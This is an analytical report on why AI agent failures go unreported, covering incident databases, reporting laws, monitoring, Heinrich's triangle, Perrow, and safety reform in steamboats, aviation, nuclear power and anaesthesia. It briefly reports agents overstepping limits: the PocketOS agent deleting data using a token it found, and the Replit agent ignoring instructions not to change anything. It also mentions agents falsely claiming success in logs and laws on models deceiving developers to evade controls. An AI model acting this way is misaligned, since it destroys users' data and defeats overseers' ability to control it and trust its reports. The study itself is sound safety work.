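A deployer that notices every failure can still learn very little from its own records. Suppose an agent makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 tasks, and a deployer runs 5,000 tasks a year. The chance that it sees no such failure in a year is

$$0.9999^{5000} \approx 0.61.$$

So about 61% of deployers see no failures. Another 30% see one, and can't easily tell whether it is a recurring fault or a one-off. But 1,000 deployers together run 5 million tasks and see about 500 failures. If 300 of those began with a rejected login, as at PocketOS, an engineer would know to look first at how agents handle rejected logins.

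Pooling matters even more for rare and severe failures. If one in 100 of these mistakes also destroys the backups, a single deployer would expect to see that once in 200 years, while the whole group would see about five cases a year. But the benefit of pooling depends on how many failures deployers report. If they reported 2% of failures regardless of severity, the developer would hear about ten of the year's 500, and there would be a 90% chance that those ten included none of the five cases with destroyed backups.

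No one currently has a full record of AI agent failures. Trout and colleagues point out that developers and deployers have detailed logs of only their own systems, while outside researchers see a wider range of failures but only the public ones. Insurers could combine these two kinds of data, but they were slow to do so for hacking. The major cyber insurers didn't form their data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, until 2021.

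### What the public records capture

According to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), the best-known public records are the AI Incident Database, which groups public reports of the same event into one entry, and the OECD's monitor, which collects incidents and hazards from news media worldwide in near real time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew on the AI Incident Database when it had 1,505 records. These collections help people find cases, but they mostly miss failures that nobody publicises. Wei and Heim add that independent databases lack support from companies and governments, and often lack the details needed to prevent a repeat.

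In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more detailed record of agent incidents. They searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. For each entry, they required a retrievable source and a supporting quotation from it. After they merged duplicates, 487 records remained, covering 2022 to early September 2026, and a second person checked each one.

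Most of these 487 records describe attacks that researchers demonstrated or vulnerabilities that someone reported, rather than mishaps. Only five of those 285 caused real harm. The records closest to mishaps are 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. The records also often lack details an engineer would want. For 390 of the 487, the sources don't indicate whether any safeguard worked, and the access that the agent's tools had is listed as "unknown" in every record.

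The registry also reflects who chooses to publish. Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

Cyera, which also sells security products, counted 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an attacker, twice as many as Kumar and colleagues found over a longer period. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out and sort the relevant ones, and reviewed the results by hand. Their category totals add up to 218, and they don't explain the difference. They also say that PocketOS permanently lost some data, but Railway had apparently recovered it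 a month before they published. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* used a broader definition and found 695 agent incidents in two public databases. These counts differ so much that a year-on-year rise in any one of them could easily come from a change in how people searched.

### What companies must report

Governments could fill some of these gaps by requiring reports, but the main laws are aimed at much larger events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

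- someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- the developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a "catastrophic risk" leads to actual harm;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision. An agent that accidentally deleted $2 billion worth of records might therefore not qualify, and the PocketOS deletion clearly doesn't. The Hugging Face break-in was a cyberattack, but it presumably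 caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but allows less time to report incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the deadline as 72 hours. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article, also lists a 24-hour limit for urgent dangers.

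The EU AI Act has a lower threshold, since its definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to one person's health or to property. One set of reporting duties covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but not most coding agents. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report. That duty could in principle cover a deleted business database, if regulators treated the data as property and the harm as serious.

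| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |
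| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national regulators | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |

These laws don't help much if the developer never finds out about an incident. New York's governor seems to have anticipated this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her terms for signing the original bill, which allowed a developer to describe the limits of its own knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an outsider had modified.

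Other companies may not learn much from the reports either. CalMatters (2025) says the public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with trade secrets removed. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what, if anything, will happen after a company files a report.

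### How lawsuits discourage written findings

A company that investigates a mishap thoroughly may create evidence against itself. Suppose a deployer faces a $500,000 lawsuit. A frank written report would help it avoid $30,000 of future losses, but would also raise its chance of losing the case from 20% to 30%, which has an expected cost of $50,000. The deployer would be $20,000 better off without the report, even if the same findings would save 1,000 other deployers $1,000 each.

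Trout and colleagues say there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. After a breach, an insured company typically calls a hotline, and the insurer assigns it a lawyer, who brings in forensic investigators. In the US, material that a lawyer commissions to prepare for a lawsuit is often privileged, meaning the other side can't demand to see it. This arrangement gets the company expert help quickly, but it also gives everyone involved a reason not to share the findings. According to Trout and colleagues, companies have suppressed findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, sometimes with their insurers' help. They take this from earlier research and don't estimate how common it is.

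Larger damages, such as those Weil proposes, would make a frank report cost even more. If the lawsuit in the example were for $1 million, the report would cost the deployer $100,000 instead of $50,000. The rule that keeps evidence of later repairs out of court helps only partly, since many US courts don't apply it to the investigation that led to the repair. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and to change the rules on what evidence companies must hand over. They oppose blanket immunity for companies that pass a safety certification, because it would weaken the incentives that liability insurance creates.

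### How more failures could come to light

Developers and tool makers can find some failures without waiting for a complaint. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that watch what an agent does and stop it or alert a person when something looks wrong. A monitor could catch a needless $375-a-month database on the first day. But the report warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that poorly tuned monitors may overwhelm people with alerts. If a monitor caught 90% of the 500 failures in the earlier example and wrongly flagged 1% of the other tasks, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in 100 would point to a real failure. Monitoring will probably work best if limited to actions that are hard to undo.

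Companies have also published detailed accounts of their failures, and OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to discover its own three break-ins. But these were break-ins at outside organisations, and a developer has less reason to publish an account of an agent deleting a customer's files.

For everyday mishaps, confidential reporting looks more promising. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that few systems try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people won't volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine them. They suggest a separate system for each. In US aviation, for example, NASA collects confidential safety reports but doesn't regulate airlines. Trout and colleagues propose an anonymous database at NIST, the US standards agency, open to developers, their employees, deployers and insurers.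 They think companies could share agent failures more safely than hacking incidents, because an attacker can do little with an error rate. But they doubt that developers would volunteer near misses that could damage their reputation.

### The share of failures that gets reported

To know whether any of this is working, researchers would need the reporting rate, the share of all agent failures that reaches someone able to fix the agent. They could estimate the total number of failures from the overlap between existing lists, but the estimate would probably be too low. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 are on both. The second list then contains 15% of the incidents on the first. If it also contains 15% of all incidents, there must have been 1,000. This calculation assumes that the lists are independent, and Kumar and colleagues caution that their sources overlap and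 aren't a random sample. A headline can put the same incident on both lists, which lowers the estimate, and neither list includes failures that nobody mentions.

An audit would give a better estimate of the share of failures that developers hear about. If 100 deployers each let independent reviewers check the complete logs of 5,000 tasks, the reviewers would expect to find about 50 cases of a type of failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks. If the developer had heard about five of them, the reporting rate would be about 10%, though with so few cases it could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. The reviewers would also have to check what happened to the deployer's systems, because an agent can falsely claim in the log that it succeeded.

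The audit would have to be repeated, because a change in the reporting rate can look like a change in safety. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise in December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents, but users may also have become more likely to report failures. Trout and colleagues calculated that public incidents per use fell by 80% from 2023 to 2025. If the reporting rate also fell by 80%, perhaps because small failures stopped being news, agents were no safer per use in 2025 than in 2023.

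## Whether small and large accidents have the same causes

Even a complete record of mishaps would help prevent a catastrophic accident only if the two share causes. Safety managers have argued about a similar question since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published a ratio of small to large industrial accidents.

### Heinrich's triangle

According to Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, Heinrich studied accidents at about 1,500 organisations, including those that damaged equipment or materials without hurting anyone. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers usually draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives the underlying counts as 1,666 major injuries (including deaths)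 and 48,334 minor ones among 550,000 accidents. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) notes that Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check these counts.

People have used the triangle to support two claims. The first is that workplaces with more small accidents also have more large ones. The second is that small and large accidents have the same causes, so preventing the small ones also prevents the large ones. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

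Suppose cause $i$ produces $n_i$ accidents a year, and each has a probability $p_i$ of killing someone. The expected number of fatal accidents is

$$\sum_i n_i p_i.$$

A hypothetical warehouse has 290 hand cuts a year, which never kill anyone, and 10 forklift collisions, each with a 10% chance of killing someone, so it averages one death a year. Thicker gloves that halved the cuts would reduce accidents from 300 to 155 but save no lives. Slower forklifts that halved the collisions would reduce accidents only to 295 but would halve the deaths. A warehouse twice the size would have twice as many cuts and deaths, so a researcher comparing warehouses would find a strong link between cuts and deaths.

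### What the mining data show

The largest tests use records from US mines, which must report injuries and certain dangerous events to the government. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and checked whether accidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine the next year. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6. But big mines have more accidents of every kind, and when the researchers controlled for hours worked and other types of accident, the figure fell to 1.37. Each additional near miss raised the odds by 2%, so 35 more would double them. Less serious injuries no longer predicted deaths.

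A follow-up study, *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), covered 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. Near misses again predicted deaths, but now less serious injuries did too, and disabling injuries didn't. The injury results look fragile because they changed between studies that share seven years of data and used slightly different models. The result for near misses is more consistent.

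These studies test the claim about frequency. For causes, Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, list the ten most common causes at each level of severity in the 2000–2012 data. Four of them show how much the pattern changes:

| Cause | Deaths | Permanent disabilities | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 29% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
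| Machinery | 19% | 24% | 11% | Not in top ten |
| Handling materials | Not in top ten | 46% | 34% | Not in top ten |
| Roof falls | 9% | 2% | 3% | 73% |

In mines, lifting and carrying cause the most injuries but hardly any deaths, so a mine that bought better lifting equipment could greatly improve its injury record without making a death much less likely. Near-miss records contain almost nothing about the most common cause of death, because mines must report a roof fall even if it hurts nobody but don't have to report a truck that narrowly misses a miner.

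They may predict deaths partly because a roof fall indicates that a mine is underground, and underground mines are generally more dangerous than the sand and gravel operations that made up 46% of the sample. Yorio and Moore controlled for the hours people worked at a mine but not for whether they worked underground.

### Evidence from other workplaces

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, found no association between injury rates and deaths at ten construction organisations over 15 years. They concluded that injuries and deaths have different causes, but their result only weakly supports this. They also found that 96–98% of the variation in injury rates was random, and such a noisy measure could easily fail to predict something as rare as a death. They report that their data cover 3.26 trillion hours of work,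 which must be wrong, because that would take about 109 million people working full time for 15 years.

The answer also depends on how broadly you define a cause. *Factors Associated with Fatal Occupational Accidents among Mexican Workers* reports that failing to secure something or prevent a known danger was the most common unsafe act at every level of severity. But transport was involved in 40% of deaths, compared with 9% of temporary disabilities and 5% of injuries without disability. So the same kind of carelessness may cause both small and large accidents, with the severity depending on what the careless person was working with.

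In *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* (2026), Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues measured what share of the most dangerous ("high-energy") hazards, such as suspended loads, had a "direct control" at 31 utility and construction organisations. A direct control is a safeguard that still works when a worker makes an unrelated mistake. Each extra percentage point of hazards with such a control was associated with about 3% fewer serious injuries and deaths over the following four months, though the study can't show that the controls caused the difference. Oddly, organisations with better safety briefings before each job had more serious injuries. The researchers suggest that these organisations may report such injuries more fully.

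Companies with lower past injury rates also tended to control high-energy hazards better. This somewhat supports Heinrich, since a company that is careful about small dangers may be careful about large ones too. But it doesn't mean that reducing the small dangers will reduce the large ones.

### The Texas City explosion

Believing in the triangle can be dangerous. Taubitz, General Motors' global safety director in the late 1980s, noticed that the hazards killing workers were unrelated to those causing sprains. He says in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the triangle was "a huge barrier" when he tried to convince senior managers of this.

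BP had a similar problem at its oil refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery's injury rate had been improving before the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and concluded that the low injury rate had misled BP about the risk of a major accident.

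Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains. Suppose a refinery has 50 such injuries a year and a 1-in-200 chance of an explosion. Handrails and gloves cut the injuries to 25, while worn instruments that nobody replaces raise the chance of an explosion to 1 in 100. Managers who judge safety by the injury rate would see a 50% improvement, even though an explosion had become twice as likely.

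Smaller events resembling the explosion had already happened at Texas City. Workers had let the liquid rise too high during most of the tower's recent start-ups, and flammable vapour had escaped from the same vent system several times in the previous decade. These events shared causes with the disaster, but the injury rate didn't include them. The explosion is therefore good evidence against relying on that rate, but it does little to show that large accidents come without warning.

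A company that uses AI agents could make the same mistake by counting mishaps per thousand tasks. If a new version of an agent makes half as many coding errors but can also move money, the count may fall while the possible damage grows.

### Perrow's argument about connected systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have disasters however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. They are also what Perrow called tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Failures that would be harmless alone can then combine into a disaster. Adding safeguards doesn't necessarily help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

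A hypothetical system has three safeguards, each of which fails on one day in 100. Staff see each safeguard fail three or four times a year and get good at repairing it. If the failures are independent, all three will fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if a faulty software update disables all three once in 1,000 days, the system will lose all its protection about every three years. Staff could study every earlier repair and find no sign of the risk from updates.

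One of Perrow's main examples was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A valve stuck open, the control panel was misleading, and the operators reduced the flow of cooling water when the reactor needed more.

Critics reply that a smaller event had already revealed this combination. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues about the mistake, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Other researchers point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people run tightly connected systems with few disasters, partly because they study small anomalies.

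The Davis-Besse case shows that Perrow's best-known example was more preventable than he suggested. However, the right warning is much easier to pick out after a disaster. Also, aircraft carrier crews repeat much the same operations thousands of times, while the models behind AI agents can change every few months. A small failure of one model may not help much in predicting how the next will interact with other software.

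Perrow's argument also suggests giving people more time to step in, which doesn't require predicting the exact accident. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions does this for stored data.

### Four causes of agent failures

A fix can make an agent's mistakes less frequent or limit the damage they do. Limiting damage can be more than a superficial fix, because some limits work for large accidents as well as small ones. Other limits reduce the damage only from small accidents.

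Suppose that each year a deployer's agent wrongly deletes data 19 times, at $50,000 each time, and sends one mistaken payment, which has a 1-in-500 chance of being ruinously large. If backups reduce the cost of each deletion to $1,000, the deployer's yearly loss from deletions falls from $950,000 to $19,000, but the chance of ruin is still 1 in 500. The deployer also has less reason to find out why the agent keeps making mistakes.

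**Excessive access.** The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had found a token with full control of the account. After such a loss, the deployer will probably cancel the token and add a backup. That protects the data but leaves any other powerful tokens in place. Giving every agent only the permissions its task needs would protect against much more, because it limits the damage whatever caused the mistake. It is the closest equivalent to a direct control on a high-energy hazard. However, an agent that manages payments has to be able to make them, so the deployer can limit their size but can't remove the danger.

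The same agent apparently guessed, wrongly, that the deletion would affect only test data. After small losses like this, people tend to add backups, delays and separate databases, none of which makes the agent guess less often. If a company later uses a similar agent to control industrial equipment, the agent will still tend to guess, but the backups will be useless. Training the agent to check what a command will affect before running it would reduce both dangers, if it also checks in situations unlike those in its training.

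Replit's agent disregarded repeated instructions not to change anything. The quickest response is to word the instruction more forcefully, but that may not work. Replit worked on a planning-only mode, which would prevent this failure while it is switched on. Software can enforce a limit such as "don't write to this database", but not one such as "don't do anything the customer would object to". Deployers still have to rely on the agent to obey limits of the second kind, so protecting the database leaves much of the larger danger in place.

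A faulty model update could cause agents at thousands of deployers to fail on the same day. A deployer that suffers a small loss will typically go back to the previous version or switch the agent off, which doesn't protect the others. The developer can reduce the risk of widespread failure by releasing each update to a few customers first. If 100 deployers each run 20 tasks a day with the new version, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks has about an 86% chance of appearing on the first day. As Perrow's argument implies, though, this trial would miss a fault that appears only when thousands of agents respond to the same outage by flooding a payment service with repeated requests.

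The same fix can therefore be useful against one large accident and useless against another:

| Fix | One very large mistaken payment | The same deletion at 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | No effect | Restore the data, if the agents can't delete them too |
| A 48-hour delay on deletions | No effect | Allows an undo, if someone notices in time |
| Narrower permissions | Limit the amount | Prevent deletions wherever deployers have set them up |
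| Training the agent to check first | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely, unless all the agents share a blind spot |

### Evidence that would settle the 2019 dispute

In 2019 Rohin Shah expected developers to notice small AI failures and fix their causes, but he also expected people to disagree over whether the fixes were real or superficial. A developer could test whether a fix is real by comparing successive models on failures that share a cause but look different. The tests should run in a sealed copy of the system with the safeguards outside the agent switched off, since a backup or a permission limit could make an unchanged agent look safer.

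For example, a developer learns that its agent deletes data on wrong assumptions, and fixes the problem in the next model. Researchers then test both models on deletions and on payments, without telling the developer beforehand that payments will be included. The results might look like this:

| Failures per 1,000 tests | Old model | New model if the fix is superficial | New model if the fix is real |
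|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes data on a wrong assumption | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends money on a wrong assumption | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Makes an arithmetic mistake | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The arithmetic tests measure how much the new model has improved in general. If arithmetic mistakes also fell from 10 to 2, the fix might not have contributed to the drop in mistaken payments. Researchers would need about 1,500 payment tests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10 mistakes per 1,000 tests to 2. After OpenAI repaired the model that had failed in internal use, it reported better results on tests built from the failures it had already seen, but either kind of fix could produce that result.

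These comparisons wouldn't answer the other objection from 2019, that more capable systems will fail in ways that have no smaller version. Researchers could test that by checking whether each serious failure of a new model had the same cause as a minor failure in the previous model's logs. Because a warning is easier to find in hindsight, one group of reviewers should describe the causes of the minor failures without knowing what happened later, and another group could compare those descriptions with the serious failures. If most serious failures had a match, Shah's expectation would look sound, at least for the generations of models in the study. If few did, developers couldn't count on small losses to reveal the next large danger, even if they fixed every cause they found.

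## Technologies whose early accidents built safety practice

Steam power, commercial aviation, nuclear power and anaesthesia all became safer after people studied what had gone wrong. They are the best precedents for the hope that AI agents will improve in the same way. But in most of these cases reform started only after a disaster, and some of the improvement came from better technology.

### Steam boilers

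On early American steamboats, the main engine drove the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped when the boat stopped at a dock. The crew usually kept making steam to save time. The water level fell, the exposed metal overheated and weakened, and sometimes the boiler burst. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Few victims sued, partly because the typical owner couldn't have paid them.

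*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how Congress reacted to individual disasters. After a boiler explosion killed about 60 people in 1830, the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study the problem. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that the water turned into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and people went on arguing about the causes for more than a decade.

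In April 1838 an explosion on the steamboat *Moselle* killed 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety law. It required two boiler inspections a year but gave inspectors no standard to apply, and their only income was the $5 the boat's owner paid for each inspection. A much stricter law followed in 1852, after seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. It required inspectors to test every boiler each year at one and a half times its working pressure, engineers to hold licences, and each boat to have a safety valve in a locked case.

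Averaging the yearly rates that Langlois and his co-authors give shows how much safer the boats became:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before the first law took effect | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852, under the 1838 law | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, under the 1852 law | 2 | 28 |

The three economists attribute much of this to better equipment and management. A separate pump, for example, let crews feed the boilers while the boat was docked. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile were about 63% lower than the earlier trend predicted, and they think the 1852 law was probably the reason. But the trend alone would have more than halved the 1852 rate by 1860.

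They found no effect from the 1838 law. But in their yearly figures, explosions per billion person-miles fell from an average of 23 in 1833–1838 to 10 in 1839–1844, then barely changed until the next law, so even weak inspections may have helped.

The deadliest steamboat explosion happened after the accident rate had already become much lower. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded with freed Union prisoners of war, blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,800 people, many times more than any earlier accident.

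Factory boilers were exploding too. According to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, many people dismissed explosions as "acts of God" and factory owners expected to lose a worker or two. In 1866 a group of engineers and businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which Munich Re now owns. The company paid when an insured boiler exploded, so it had a reason to look for faults beforehand. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reproduced one of the company's early monthly reports, which counted 332 boilers examined and the defects inspectors found in them.

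According to a timeline from the National Board of boiler inspectors, the company's own construction standards date to 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them a year later. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) drafted rules for Massachusetts after an accident there. It produced the first edition of its national Boiler Code in 1914, about a century after fatal steamboat boiler accidents began. Some manufacturers and railway managers opposed the code, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

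### Commercial aviation

In the 1950s only about 20% of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year. By 1991 there were four or five, although airlines operated 10 to 20 times as many flights as in 1955. These figures come from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked for industries that oil companies could learn from. By these figures, accidents per flight fell by at least 96%.

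Passengers and crews suffered most from the early plane crashes, but airlines and manufacturers also lost business. The commission thinks the industry improved mainly because neither the public nor the government would have let it operate with frequent crashes. Pilots also had a personal reason to care about safety, since a crash would probably kill them.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines. It became fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as freely as it criticises an airline. US law also keeps its conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, which lets investigators publish a frank account.

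Confidential reporting in aviation began after pilots at one airline were not warned about a near miss at another. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

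The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the next year. NASA removes names and other identifying details, looks for hazards and sends out warnings. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine them or suspend their licence for it. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

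It is hard to say how many crashes the reporting scheme prevented. Jet engines were more reliable than piston engines, radar and navigation improved, and the accident rate had already fallen a long way before NASA received its first report. After the TWA crash, the FAA also made airlines fit an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The alarm and the reporting scheme address the same danger and arrived at about the same time, so researchers can't use the accident record to separate their effects.

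### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 killed nobody, but it destroyed a reactor and frightened the public. It cost the owner heavily and hurt the rest of the industry by helping to stop nuclear power from expanding in the US for three decades. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, as well as obey stricter government rules. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

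The National Commission describes how INPO worked in 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks on site and watched staff handle simulated emergencies. INPO shared useful lessons with every plant without naming the site they came from.

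INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, for problems serious enough to require a shutdown. Once a year, its president read the grades to the 26 chief executives in private. Any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The companies' mutual insurer could also see the grades, and charged less to insure plants with better grades against damage and lost output. A company that left INPO would probably have lost this insurance.

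The companies accepted inspection because each could be harmed by the others' mistakes. Suppose each of the 26 has a 1% chance per year of a serious accident that would cost every company $1 billion by turning the public against nuclear power. If one company halves its own risk, it saves $5 million a year on average. If inspections halve the risk at all 26, each company saves $130 million a year, which gives it a strong reason to tolerate criticism of its own plant.

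The nuclear power writer Devanney emphasises a more direct link, which is that nuclear companies in effect insured one another. The federal Price-Anderson Act required them to share the cost of an accident at any plant if it exceeded the owner's insurance. But in 1979 the law limited each company's contribution to $5 million per reactor, so the fear of losing the whole industry was probably the stronger motive.

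INPO, created after a partial meltdown, took years to gain authority. From December 1984, its inspectors found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, eventually shut the plant down. A panel convened by INPO then criticised the owner's restart plan so harshly that several executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO was now forcing changes over failures that had caused no accident and hurt nobody, though it needed a regulator with the power to close the plant.

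Reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Industry officials credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but owners also had a financial reason to improve, because reactors earn more when they run more. Safety is harder to measure. US reactors had operated for about 3,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown, but that record gives 95% confidence only that the meltdown rate was below about one in 1,000 reactor-years.

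Inspectors could also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, down to its thin inner lining. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

### Anaesthesia

Of the four technologies, only anaesthesia was reformed because of the cost of many separate injuries rather than a famous disaster. In the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3% of insured US doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid to injured patients, and their insurance premiums rose sharply. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999), written by the project's director, explains how the profession used insurers' files to find out why.

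Volunteer anaesthetists visited insurance companies and read files on claims that had been settled or decided. A file typically held the hospital record, statements from staff and experts' opinions. The volunteers filled in a standard form, and other anaesthetists checked their judgments. The resulting database didn't identify the patient, doctor, hospital or insurer. By 1999 it held more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations.

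In 14 of the first 900 claims, a healthy young patient's heart had suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. Six died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage, although staff had responded appropriately by the standards of the time. A single hospital might never have seen two such cases. The researchers suspected that chest compressions weren't getting enough blood to the brain, and advised doctors to give adrenaline earlier.

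Breathing problems caused a much larger share of the deaths and brain damage. Two new devices could reveal them in time. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which can show that a breathing tube is in the wrong place. The society decided to require these checks partly because of the claims data. Cheney says the society might have written the standards anyway, but at the time it had no other substantial national evidence.

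Insurers then rewarded doctors who followed the standards. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, reports that a state-controlled insurer in Massachusetts began offering discounts in 1987. A participating anaesthetist's premium for one type of policy fell from $24,268 before the first rate cut to about $13,800 by July 1990. Sources disagree about how many oxygen deprivation claims the insurer received before the change. Turpin gives an average of six to eight a year, while APSF's *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* counts 27 in 18 months. Both report none in 1988.

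Nationally, death and brain damage also became a much smaller share of claims. Cheney cautions that this could mean either fewer severe injuries or more claims for minor ones. He thinks lower premiums point to fewer severe injuries, but claims can't show whether the new monitors were responsible.

The tenfold fall in deaths that Trout and colleagues cite is also uncertain. *Anesthesia safety* (Lagasse, 2002) reviewed death rates from 1966 to 2000, along with recent records from two university practices, and found too little evidence of a decline, partly because researchers had defined anaesthesia deaths differently. There is much better evidence that claims and premiums fell.

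### Disasters, small losses and selection bias

| Technology | What prompted reform | Time to an effective response | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Repeated disasters | 22 years, from the 1830 study to the 1852 law | Explosions per mile down about 93% from 1825–1838 to 1853–1860 |
| Airliners | Public fear of crashes; for confidential reporting, one crash | Under two years for confidential reporting; decades for safety as a whole | Accidents per flight down at least 96% from 1955 to 1991 |
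| Nuclear power | A partial meltdown that killed nobody | Nine months to found INPO; about nine years for it to gain authority | No second US meltdown, but too rare to measure |
| Anaesthesia | Rising premiums | About four years, from the 1984 claims project to fewer claims in Massachusetts | Fewer severe claims; fall in deaths disputed |

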